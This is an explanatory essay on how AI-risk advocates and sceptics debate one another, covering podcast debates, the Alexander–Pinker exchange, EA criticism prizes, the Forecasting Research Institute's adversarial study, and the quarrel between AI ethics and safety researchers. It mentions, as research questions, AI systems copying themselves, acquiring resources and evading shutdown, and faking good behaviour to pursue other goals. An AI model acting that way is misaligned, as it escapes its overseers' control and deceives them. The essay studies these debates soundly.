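Podcast debates have mostly dropped the audience vote. In November 2024 Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram for around four hours on the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk*. Wolfram accepted that AI carries risks but questioned whether AI systems would develop the sort of goals that Yudkowsky fears, and they spent much of the time discussing what it means for a machine to want something. Neither gave up his main position, but listeners could at least see that Yudkowsky was willing to let someone question his definitions at length.

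Liron Shapira's *Doom Debates* is the most regular forum for these debates. Shapira both hosts the show and argues against his guests, but he publishes transcripts and links to their writing, so readers can check whether he has treated them fairly.

In April 2026, days after the firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home, Shapira hosted Steven Balik, an activist short seller (an investor who bets publicly against companies) who had called Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist". Shapira opened the episode, *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs*, by admitting that he belonged to PauseAI and that the attacker had in a sense been a member too, because he had joined its Discord server. PauseAI had denied that the attacker was a member, so Shapira conceded slightly more than the organisation did.

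Balik also gave some ground, though he kept calling Yudkowsky an esoterrorist. He said Yudkowsky was "calling for bombing stuff". Shapira objected that they had spent the whole discussion agreeing that this wasn't really so, and that the *Time* article was at most "a minor agitation". Balik then said he would call Yudkowsky an esoterrorist if Yudkowsky was going to *mention* airstrikes. Mentioning airstrikes is a much weaker accusation than calling for bombing. Balik also said he thought Yudkowsky was mostly full of hot air, which is hard to reconcile with calling him a terrorist.

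In its chapter list, the show credits Shapira with passing the "ideological Turing test", which means stating an opponent's view well enough that people who hold it would accept it as their own. Passing is a better sign of openness than winning the debate, because it requires having listened. The credit would be more convincing if it came from someone other than the show. Shapira could also have faced a harder opponent than Balik, who thinks the whole subject is nonsense.

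Shapira made a more interesting concession when his opponent wasn't there. In early October 2026 he and the writer Robert Wright discussed the economist Tyler Cowen's question of why people who expect doom don't bet against the stock market. In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, Shapira answered that even a valuation that allows for doom puts shares at about 20 times next year's profits, roughly where American shares already trade. But he titled the next chapter "Interest Rates: Where Cowen Has Me". The argument about interest rates is usually that people who expect to die soon have less reason to save, so lenders would demand higher interest if many of them believed in doom. Wright broadly shares Shapira's worries and the conversation wasn't a contest, which probably made it easier to concede a point to a critic.

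### Alexander challenges Pinker

The best-known debate of 2026, between Scott Alexander and Steven Pinker, never took place. Alexander is a psychiatrist whose blog, Astral Codex Ten, is among the most widely read in the rationalist community. He puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 20%, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, and wants an international agreement to slow AI down. Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, thinks such fears are badly overblown.

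On 20 September 2026 Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should defend his position in public. He offered to debate him "anywhere, anytime". He proposed an audience vote and a bet on the result, with $5,000 staked against $1,000.

Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He called formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", arguing that they turn a complex issue into a yes-or-no question and reward clever put-downs, and that the result depends on who buys a ticket. He had done only one, a Munk Debate in 2015 on whether humanity's best days lie ahead. His side won, but he recalled it as mainly unedifying, and said that Malcolm Gladwell had opened for the other side by calling his hair effeminate. He also thought that people should bet on checkable predictions rather than on whether an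 audience is persuaded.

The letter contains more concessions than any of the debates above. Pinker apologised for any unintended offence and said he admired Alexander's integrity. IT之家 reported that he admitted he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected AI companies to release them so recklessly. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unrestrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight. But he stood by the word "preposterous" for most doom scenarios, including the one in which an AI turns people into paperclips.

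Alexander answered with an open letter of his own on his blog. He agreed that debates on a stage are confrontational and bad for finding the truth, but said that wasn't why he had proposed one. He thought Pinker's public writing on AI had been "dishonorable", and joked that he had proposed a debate because California law forbids duels. He wanted to read Pinker's words back to him in front of an audience and watch him squirm. But he promised to address Pinker's arguments one by one first.

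### What they disagreed about

Pinker first argued that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and can know only what it has learned from observation and experiment.

Alexander replied that abilities tend to rise together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. He cited a study in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering. He argued that if GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, later models could be more intelligent than people in the same sense. He compared Pinker's objection to a 2017 spoof paper claiming to prove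 that machines can never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions. It can be hard to say whether a tall, thin person is bigger than a short, fat one, but a cruise ship is clearly bigger than either.

This is a good answer to the claim that "more intelligent than humans" has no clear meaning. It is a weaker answer to Pinker's point about experiments, because we can't tell from test scores rising together how much a very clever machine could achieve before it had to run a drug trial and wait for the results.

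Alexander could also point to his record of prediction. In 2022 he, Pinker, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and others argued by email about GPT-3. In Aaronson's *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Pinker's side seems more impressed by the model's blunders, and Alexander and Aaronson by its abilities. GPT-3 couldn't reliably say, for instance, how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and add another. Alexander predicted that larger models would get such questions right, and Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 answered the trophy question easily. This account of who predicted what is Alexander's own, but Pinker's admission that he underestimated language models supports it.

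Four years of emails and essays therefore settled something that a vote in a hall couldn't have. Private exchanges also changed the mind of the writer Richard Hanania, who published his emails with Pinker. In *Pinker on alignment and intelligence*, Hanania said that these emails and his conversations with another sceptic, the economist Robin Hanson, had shifted his views "quite a bit". This is only one case, and not a typical one, because he already knew both men and moved away from the advocates' position.

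### Open or combative?

Alexander's challenge made advocates look combative, as he more or less admitted. The journalist Jesse Singal noted in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that the rationalist movement claims to help people overcome their biases and debate more transparently. A leading rationalist's admission that he wanted to make a critic squirm weakens that claim. The quarrel also spread quickly from one man to a group, in language that anyone looking for a touchy in-group would have noticed. Alexander wrote that Pinker had insulted "us", and Shapira and Wright discussed whether Pinker "owes us a debate".

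Pinker did have some grounds for complaint. He said he attacks ideas, not people, and had never called Alexander names. But in a comment reposted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he wrote that people worried about AI extinction share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. This criticism of how a group thinks resembles the cult charge, though it is far from the abuse Alexander listed. Alexander's list covered things Pinker had said or shared from others, and sharing an insult is less serious than writing it.

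Alexander's long reply would probably give a fair reader a better opinion of him than the challenge would. He set out Pinker's argument in Pinker's own words before answering it, and gave evidence that Pinker could check. In November, Pinker returned to the argument at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) and distinguished AI safety from AI doom. Four days later he made his case to a fellow sceptic in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026).

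The podcasters and debating societies that would have hosted a live debate were the ones who most wanted it. Alexander wrote that they sent him many offers before Pinker had answered. They want a large audience, and a live debate draws a larger one than a careful essay.

### Refusing a platform, and being refused one

Some critics complain that they aren't invited to debate. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the linguist Emily Bender objects that the news treats AI industry insiders as the experts, whether boosters or doomers, and ignores critics or puts them in a "sceptics box". Prospect gives the example of Geoffrey Hinton on the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026. When he called a colleague's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow." It would have helped viewers to have a well-informed opponent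 there to respond.

But Prospect also argues that the real dispute is about framing, not probability. A critic who believes this concedes a lot by accepting a motion like the one in Toronto, since arguing that the risk is 1% rather than 10% already treats extinction as the question to discuss. Critics who decline such a debate aren't necessarily cowards, and neither are advocates who decline to debate whether they are a cult.

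Some critics also refuse to argue. On SneerClub, a forum for mocking rationalists, a user said they enjoyed the mockery but still took AI risk very seriously. A moderator locked the thread because "sneerclub is not debate club", according to *r/SneerClub archives*. An anonymous joke forum has no obligation to host debate, so this is little evidence about critics in general. The EA Forum, by contrast, hosts a copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an attack on the movement by the founders of Mechanize.

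Barnett and colleagues complained in that essay that there is "no standard argument to respond to". This is a problem for any debate, because a sceptic can spend an hour rebutting the paperclip maximiser argument to an advocate who never believed it, and both can leave thinking they won. The mismatch is harder to ignore in an adversarial collaboration, where opponents have to write down together what would count as being wrong.

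## Do criticism contests and joint studies with sceptics answer the groupthink charge?

Some advocates have gone beyond debate and paid strangers to criticise them, and a few have worked for weeks with people who think their fears are overblown. Both efforts are meant to answer the charge of groupthink. The psychologist Irving Janis used that word for what happens when a close group values agreement so highly that its members stop weighing alternatives. His examples included disasters such as the Bay of Pigs invasion, before which some of President Kennedy's advisers kept their doubts to themselves.

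A group can publish criticism and ignore it, so publishing it is weak evidence against groupthink. The evidence would be stronger if members dissented under their own names and kept their jobs and grants, if outsiders helped decide which criticism was good, or if the group changed its behaviour afterwards. Members could also say beforehand what would change their minds, since accusers use "faith" to mean, roughly, an unshakeable belief.

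### Paying for criticism in 2022

In 2022 effective altruists held a contest for the best criticism of their own movement. *Announcing a contest* offered $100,000 in prizes and set a deadline of 1 September. The organisers received 341 entries and awarded $120,000 to 31 of them.

The largest award, $25,000, went to Alex Bates, who described himself as a relative outsider. He had rebuilt GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model and argued that it didn't account enough for uncertainty. Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for questioning an influential forecast of when AI might match people. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had based the forecast partly on the computing power of the human brain. One of the smaller prizes, $5,000, went to Nuño Sempere for arguing that Open Philanthropy's $200 million of grants for criminal justice reform had done less good than its grants for global health.

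At least one contest entry may have changed how a major organisation spends its money. Joel McGuire, Samuel Dupret and Michael Plant argued that GiveWell had not sufficiently accounted for how the benefits of deworming children fade over time. GiveWell agreed that correcting this would make deworming look less cost-effective, and said that correcting it earlier would have redirected between $2 million and $8 million. This is good evidence of openness to criticism about deworming, but little evidence of openness to criticism about AI.

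At least three of the winners used pseudonyms. "AnonymousEAForumAccount" criticised the Centre for Effective Altruism, "eaanonymous1234" criticised a group that rates animal charities, and "AnonymousThrowAway" criticised how the movement hires for senior posts. They may have had ordinary reasons, or they may have feared for their careers. Although the prizes show that the movement rewards dissent, the pseudonyms suggest that some members don't trust it to do so.

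Insiders also judged the contest. Several judges had ties to the Centre for Effective Altruism, though they stood aside where they saw a conflict of interest. The blogger thezvi entered *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, which listed 21 assumptions he thought the movement left unspoken. The judges gave him $1,000 and admitted that they all had a conflict of interest in assessing it. The physicist Michael Nielsen won $5,000 for an essay that described "EA judo", in which effective altruists answer a valid objection by saying that it will make effective altruism better. Although refusing Nielsen a prize would have looked worse, giving him one looks a lot like EA judo.

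Nielsen also suggested a second panel of judges who strongly oppose effective altruism, which would have been an easy way to find out whether insiders were choosing the criticism they found tolerable. A left-leaning judge noticed that the movement's loudest online critics hadn't entered, and guessed why: "Why make EA better if you think it should disappear?"

The contest's worst failure was overlooking Sam Bankman-Fried. One entry argued that reliance on rich donors such as him gave the movement conflicts of interest that it didn't acknowledge. It won nothing, though a judge later listed it among the entries worth reading. A reader commenting on the results asked why nobody had examined the source of Bankman-Fried's wealth. His company FTX collapsed the next month. *Prizes for EA red teaming* quotes a forum user who understood that FTX had paid for the contest. That would mean Bankman-Fried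 funded it, but the claim is hearsay.

### Prizes for changing a funder's mind about AI

FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, announced a contest with much larger prizes on 23 September 2022, according to EA Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* (2022). The fund published its own estimates about AI and offered $500,000 to anyone whose analysis changed one of them by a large enough amount.

| Claim | Fund's estimate | Estimate that would earn $500,000 |
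|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control will cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential | 15% | 7% or 35% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% |

Larger changes would have earned up to $1.5 million. The fund also planned a check on its judges. According to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, a panel of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, would review some of the popular entries for any that deserved a prize but hadn't received one. The contest was better designed than the one for critics of effective altruism, because the fund defined a change of mind in numbers and gave outsiders some power over the result. It also rewarded people who thought the fund wasn't worried enough.

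FTX collapsed while contestants were still writing, so nobody found out whether the fund would have paid a sceptic for persuading it to cut its estimate to 7%.

Open Philanthropy (2023) revived the idea with $225,000 for six essays, partly to encourage people who had started work for the FTX prize to publish it. The essays had to be about the likelihood of AGI or the danger from it, so a critic who thought these were the wrong questions could not win. Within those limits, the sceptics did very well. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won a prize for the argument from interest rates, which Liron Shapira later partly conceded to Tyler Cowen. David Wheaton estimated a chance of under 1% that an AI would by default fake good behaviour to pursue other goals. Bates won again, with an essay on how estimates of AI risk handle uncertainty.

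Open Philanthropy's own staff were among the judges. In a reply under *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, a spokesperson said that readers shouldn't assume the winning entries had changed the judges' views much. The spokesperson added that the judges had been looking for the best challenges to their worldview, so it was unsurprising that the winners were less worried than they were. This candid but slightly awkward answer leaves open whether the judges found the essays weak or admired them without changing their minds. To tell, outsiders would need each judge's estimate before and after reading.

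The same reply said that different employees might have chosen different winners, and there is some evidence that they disagreed. In an informal 2021 survey, four Open Philanthropy employees estimated the chance that AI would make the future drastically worse than it could have been. They answered 50%, 50%, 35% and 6%. Four people are a small sample, but groupthink would presumably have produced closer estimates.

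### Eight weeks with the sceptics

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity in 2022. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither side persuaded the other. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments before and had too little time to absorb them, because they had only a couple of months and a dozen other questions to consider.

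Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested that explanation in April and May 2023 and published the results the next year as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their reasoning well. For the worried side, they wanted 11 people likely to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%, and began with recommendations from Open Philanthropy's staff. Participants on both sides also had to be collaborative, which probably kept out the angriest people in the debate.

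Every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. Participants also argued on a private forum, where moderators stepped in when people became combative. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31.

Sceptics and worried participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined that as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried participants' fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited the political response to AI that spring, not the sceptics.

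Each side could state the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. A sceptic with the alias Blake even imitated the worried side's tone, beginning one of its arguments with "Their smug dismissiveness notwithstanding". Blake also made the groupthink charge directly, saying that the worried team "spends too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity". The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that if people disagreed because they hadn't been exposed to other views, the exercise would have changed their views much more.

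### How far one question could narrow the gap

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers would change someone's mind, most of which would be settled by 2030. The best one for bringing the sides together was whether the evaluator METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most capable models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade attempts to switch them off.

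The table shows what the answer would do to Blake and to Yael, a worried participant.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |

A yes would widen the gap to 30.3 points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would, while a no would narrow it to 19.2. To get a single probability of a yes, Rosenberg and colleagues combine the pair's odds. Blake's 15% is odds of 0.176 (0.15 divided by 0.85), and Yael's 31.5% is odds of 0.460. The square root of their product is 0.285, which converts to a probability of 22.2%. The expected gap is therefore 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points.

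The best question in the study would thus close about one point of the 22.7-point gap. Rosenberg and colleagues report 1.22 points, apparently because they measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale and then applied the percentage reduction to the gap. Either way, about 95% of the disagreement would remain.

The worried participants' estimates are less precise than they appear. When asked to suppose that AI had killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, they gave a median estimate of catastrophe of 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour.

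The work on cruxes gives Marc Andreessen a partial answer. Six days after the study ended, he asked what would falsify the worry, a question the worried participants had just spent eight weeks on. If METR or a similar group found no sign of the danger by 2030, their median estimate of the risk would fall from 25% to about 23%, far short of falsifying the worry. A theoretical solution to AI alignment would lower the median to 2%, but a panel chosen by the worried side would decide whether anyone had found one.

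Of the questions that could be settled by 2030, the one that mattered most to each side was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The worried group's median estimate would fall to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates, while the median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change. The sceptics would respond most to a change among superforecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated a change of mind as a sign that convincing evidence had appeared. An accuser could still call this the behaviour of a closed group, but the same charge would then apply to the superforecasters.

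The median sceptic would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if METR's answer were yes. Sceptics also said that real demonstrations would count more with them than theory, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was one. It doesn't settle the METR question, because a yes requires all three abilities, but someone could easily ask the same 22 people for new estimates.

### Why they still disagreed

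The sceptics saw a 90% chance, and the worried side an 88% chance, that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics expected delays from robotics, slow adoption and a long list of tasks that would still need people. They also doubted that a capable AI would have goals that required killing everyone.

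Rosenberg and colleagues found a more basic difference behind this, over what counts as good evidence. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and thought extinction would require a long chain of events, each of which might not happen. The worried side started from what humans did to less intelligent species, and thought survival would require such a chain. This side also trusted arguments with several theoretical steps, which the sceptics mostly didn't.

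In the 2022 tournament, neither the superforecasters' approach nor the experts' produced especially good forecasts about AI. The superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025. The experts' forecast was closer, though they may have been the more insular group.

80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism, emphasised in *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. The sceptics' median estimate for serious harm over that period was 30%, compared with 40% for the worried side. But this question also covered the loss of half the population and a collapse in average wellbeing, so the two sides were closer partly because the question was broader. Some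 sceptics did find their own low estimates alarming, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

### Who paid

The study had close ties to the AI safety network. Open Philanthropy funded it, although the study partly tested Open Philanthropy's own worldview. Its staff also recommended worried participants, suggested reading for the sceptics and supplied one of the experts who answered participants' questions. The main reading was a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder, who later commented on the report. Page Hedley, later an organiser of the 2026 staff letter, worked on the data analysis and editing.

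Much of this has an innocent explanation. If the aim was to give sceptics the strongest case for worry, it made sense to ask Open Philanthropy's staff. But the extra reading and expert sessions made the exercise a better test of whether sceptics would change their minds than of whether the worried side would.

The project was poor publicity for its funder, Open Philanthropy, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and changed their risk estimate by only 0.02 percentage points. The researchers named their funder, published their data and code, and printed the sceptics' complaints. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), a version of the study, later appeared in the journal Risk Analysis. These are decent reasons to trust the numbers, but weaker reasons to trust the choice of participants and questions, which a funder can influence without altering the data. A second funder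 who hoped for the opposite result and chose the sceptics would help more than further disclosure.

### A statement both sides could sign

In April 2025 two widely read accounts of AI's future appeared. "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. "AI as Normal Technology", by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the world gradually, as earlier inventions did. The two sides debated repeatedly. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* called the main disagreement "paradigmatic", and Narayanan and Kapoor explained in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, why a middle ground was hard to find.

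That November, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) nonetheless published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in Asterisk, a magazine with roots in effective altruism. They agreed that AI would matter at least as much as the internet, and that it might still be failing at routine tasks in 2029. They also agreed that nobody yet knows how to align AI reliably, so safety can't depend on training alone. They wanted openness from developers, independent audits and governments able to track the technology. They opposed giving AI autonomous control of critical systems and letting it improve itself repeatedly without anyone monitoring it.

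The statement answers the groupthink charge better than any of the contests did, at least on policy. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect superintelligence soon, yet they signed a call to guard against unmonitored AI self-improvement. A lawmaker can therefore support that precaution without sharing the beliefs that accusers call a creed. The statement did not settle how large the danger is, which is probably why both sides could sign it.

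The letters that Scott Alexander and Steven Pinker exchanged in 2026 were a looser form of collaboration. Each conceded points, but they didn't have to agree on any shared wording. Narayanan and Kapoor had spent years writing about AI's present failings under the name AI Snake Oil, so their signatures may persuade critics who would ignore a prize from Open Philanthropy.

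## Does treating present and future harms as one problem win over AI ethics critics?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor could sign a joint statement with the forecasters behind "AI 2027" because the two sides disagreed mainly about how fast AI will change the world. A better forecast wouldn't settle the complaint of other AI ethics critics, who argue that talk of extinction draws money, law and attention away from people AI is harming now.

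Many AI safety advocates reply that present and future harms are one problem, because the same companies cause both for the same reasons, and the same rules would reduce both. For this reply to work, it has to be true, and critics have to believe that advocates mean it. The second condition is harder to meet, because someone who cared only about extinction would also have good reason to give the same reply.

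### What the critics object to

In 2021 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and a fourth co-author published "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper about the risks of ever larger language models. Two years later the Future of Life Institute cited it in an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training. Within days the four objected in a reply published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023).

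They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way. Companies, they said, exploit workers and take data on a huge scale to build products that profit a few firms, synthetic text and images reproduce prejudice and make information less trustworthy, and power is gathering in a few hands. The four also said that the people who should have a say include workers traumatised by filtering chatbots' outputs and artists whose work companies have taken. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

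The four agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media. They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and model designs and hold them accountable for what their products do. An AI safety advocate could support most of these proposals.

In their reply, the four also objected that writing about "powerful digital minds" makes the machine look like the culprit, when "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". Treating all harms as one problem answers their complaint about distraction but not this one about blame, because an advocate who warns that AI discriminates today and may escape control tomorrow makes AI the culprit in both cases.

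The complaint about distraction spread well beyond these four. Nature's editors urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", according to *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly response to their editorial. The House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. That article also describes critics in the global South who see rich countries worrying about future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

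Advocates complain in turn that if AI systems may soon be uncontrollable, fixing their biases first could be like rearranging the deckchairs on the Titanic. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) report this comparison in *Views on AI aren't binary* and trace much of the quarrel to one disagreement. AI safety researchers think people will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, while ethics researchers think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible.

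### Shared causes and shared rules

Suppose a company releases a chatbot without letting outsiders test it, because a rival is about to release one. In the rush, nobody notices that it gives worse medical advice to people who write in dialect, or that it explains how to make a pathogen more infectious. The company keeps its training data secret, so researchers can't work out why either failure happened. If no court holds the company liable, it has little reason to take longer next time. Haste, secrecy and weak accountability caused both failures.

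The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh goes further, distinguishing a sudden AI takeover from a catastrophe that builds up as many smaller harms wear a society down. If the second kind is possible, reducing today's harms also helps prevent a catastrophe. This won't do much to reassure people who mainly fear a sudden takeover. Those who doubt both kinds of catastrophe don't need the argument to justify fighting discrimination.

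A single rule, such as a duty to report incidents, can serve both aims. Serious incidents under the EU's AI Act include deaths, disruptions of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A regulator could therefore learn about a discriminatory benefits system and a runaway agent through the same kind of report. Bristow and colleagues cite two open letters as examples of broad collaboration. One asked the EU to bring general-purpose AI under the Act, and the other asked for legal protection for independent evaluators. A researcher who tests a chatbot for racism may break the same terms of service as one who tests whether it helps with weapons, so both need that protection.

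The definition of an incident matters a great deal, though. California's SB 53 also requires companies to report serious incidents, but it was written to address catastrophes, so nobody would have to report a mistaken arrest caused by faulty face recognition. An ethics critic could fairly say that a definition this narrow keeps incident reporting from being a shared remedy.

People who fear catastrophe and people who fear the power of a few companies often disagree about open-weight models, whose weights are published. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and change it. The first group often wants to restrict the release of the most capable models' weights, because users can strip out the safeguards and nobody can recall the files. The second group often wants the weights published, so that others can study the models and build on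 them without permission. Requiring a licence to publish weights would help the first group at the expense of the second. They could compromise by requiring one only above some threshold, but where to put the threshold depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and they disagree about that.

Even the critics' own list contains a milder version of this conflict. If companies publish the design of their models, as Gebru and her co-authors wanted, they may help others build dangerous ones. Showing the design only to auditors would reduce that risk, but the public would then have to trust the auditors.

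### What extinction headlines do to readers

The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi are the best evidence on whether stories about extinction distract ordinary readers from present harms. Extinction headlines didn't consistently lower concern about those harms. ChatGPT rewrote all the headlines in the style of The New York Times so that only the content would differ between groups. The table shows how much reading five extinction headlines changed people's ratings of present harms, compared with reading none.

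| | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 3,000 Americans | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | 4,800 Americans |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes are increases, the opposite of what distraction would cause. Only the first is clearly more than chance after correcting for the 69 hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested. The drop of 0.42 narrowly missed statistical significance after the same correction.

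The June study's reported figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 either way, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely among Americans. But half the May participants were British. If the drop came mostly from them, the June study, which had no British participants, couldn't have detected it.

People also rated the impact of an existential catastrophe about the same as that of present harms, which suggests they weren't using the scale very literally. Hoes stated the conclusion cautiously, telling the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically reduce alertness to present ones.

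### Who gets the money and the laws

Surveys of readers can't show what foundations and legislatures do. A foundation's trustees could rate bias as an urgent problem and still give nearly all their money to work on extinction. A parliament has limited time for AI, so work on one harm can displace work on another even if its members consider both urgent.

The critics are right that the money is unequal. The Philadelphia Inquirer estimates that donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on persuading elite institutions about existential risk. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1.1 million for two years, while Redwood Research alone has a $36 million grant.

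But unequal funding doesn't mean that money was diverted from AI ethics. Ford's grant to DAIR came after the wave of extinction warnings and was worth about $550,000 a year, up from about $330,000 a year under its 2021 grant. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. If Dustin Moskovitz hadn't funded work on extinction risk, he would probably have spent more on malaria or farm animals, not on DAIR. Talent and officials' time are easier to divert, since a graduate student who takes an AI safety fellowship might well have studied fairness instead.

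The policy record is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered dangerous models as well as bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight discrimination by AI, praised its breadth. A few days later, at the summit at Bletchley Park, three of the four discussions of risk concerned catastrophe or related subjects, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The British organisers explained that existing processes could handle present harms better. That is a reasonable way to plan one summit, but critics have been told before that someone else will deal with these harms.

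### Joining the fields on paper

Scholars have tried to end the quarrel by showing that it rests on stereotypes. Bristow and colleagues describe two caricatures, "Ethics" and "Alignment", then list what people in both camps share, such as support for many of the same policies and a belief that companies don't take responsibility seriously. They borrow the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept and a conception. People can accept the concept of AI safety while rejecting the longtermist conception of it, just as they can want justice and disagree about what it requires.

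Some ethics researchers want safety advocates to admit that extinction talk benefits AI companies, whether or not the danger is real, because it makes their products sound powerful. Advocates rarely admit this, although they could do so without giving up any belief about risk. Feelings were evidently raw, since Bristow and colleagues withheld some references to protect individuals and thanked no one by name because of the "sensitivity of the topic".

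In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 AI safety papers. Most dealt with ordinary engineering problems, and the largest group concerned systems that fail on noisy or unusual data. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue that presenting the field as work on existential risk excludes researchers with other motives, misleads the public, and makes people who doubt that risk resist safety measures in general.

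However, their search terms included "robust", so they would have caught many papers by engineers with no ties to effective altruism. They also left out forums such as LessWrong and stopped collecting papers in November 2023. The review is good evidence that people can make AI safer without believing in doom, but weaker evidence about those whom critics accuse, who mostly write outside the sources it covered.

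Two later studies measured how little the fields mix. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 conference papers by keyword and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The figure rose to 89.7% when they removed the 200 best-connected authors, so a few people account for much of the collaboration between fields. But about half of the authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both fields, which suggests that moving between them is easier than it might seem from the 83.1% figure.

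Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had an AI model judge whether 3,555 AI ethics and safety papers engaged with the other field's arguments. It judged that 95.4% did not. Among the rest, 21 ethics papers tried to connect the two fields' problems and 26 attacked the safety side. Safety papers were more likely to try to connect the fields, as 38 did, and much less likely to attack. They were also about twice as likely as ethics papers to mention the other field's concerns without really engaging with them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that such mentions can become "rhetorical cover" for carrying on as before.

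The counts are approximate, because the two researchers' own scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after they read its reasons. Journal papers may also understate the hostility, which is often worse on social media. Still, if the reply had won over many ethics researchers, more than 21 of about 1,775 papers should show it. Most of these researchers seem to have neither accepted nor rejected the reply, because they write about something else.

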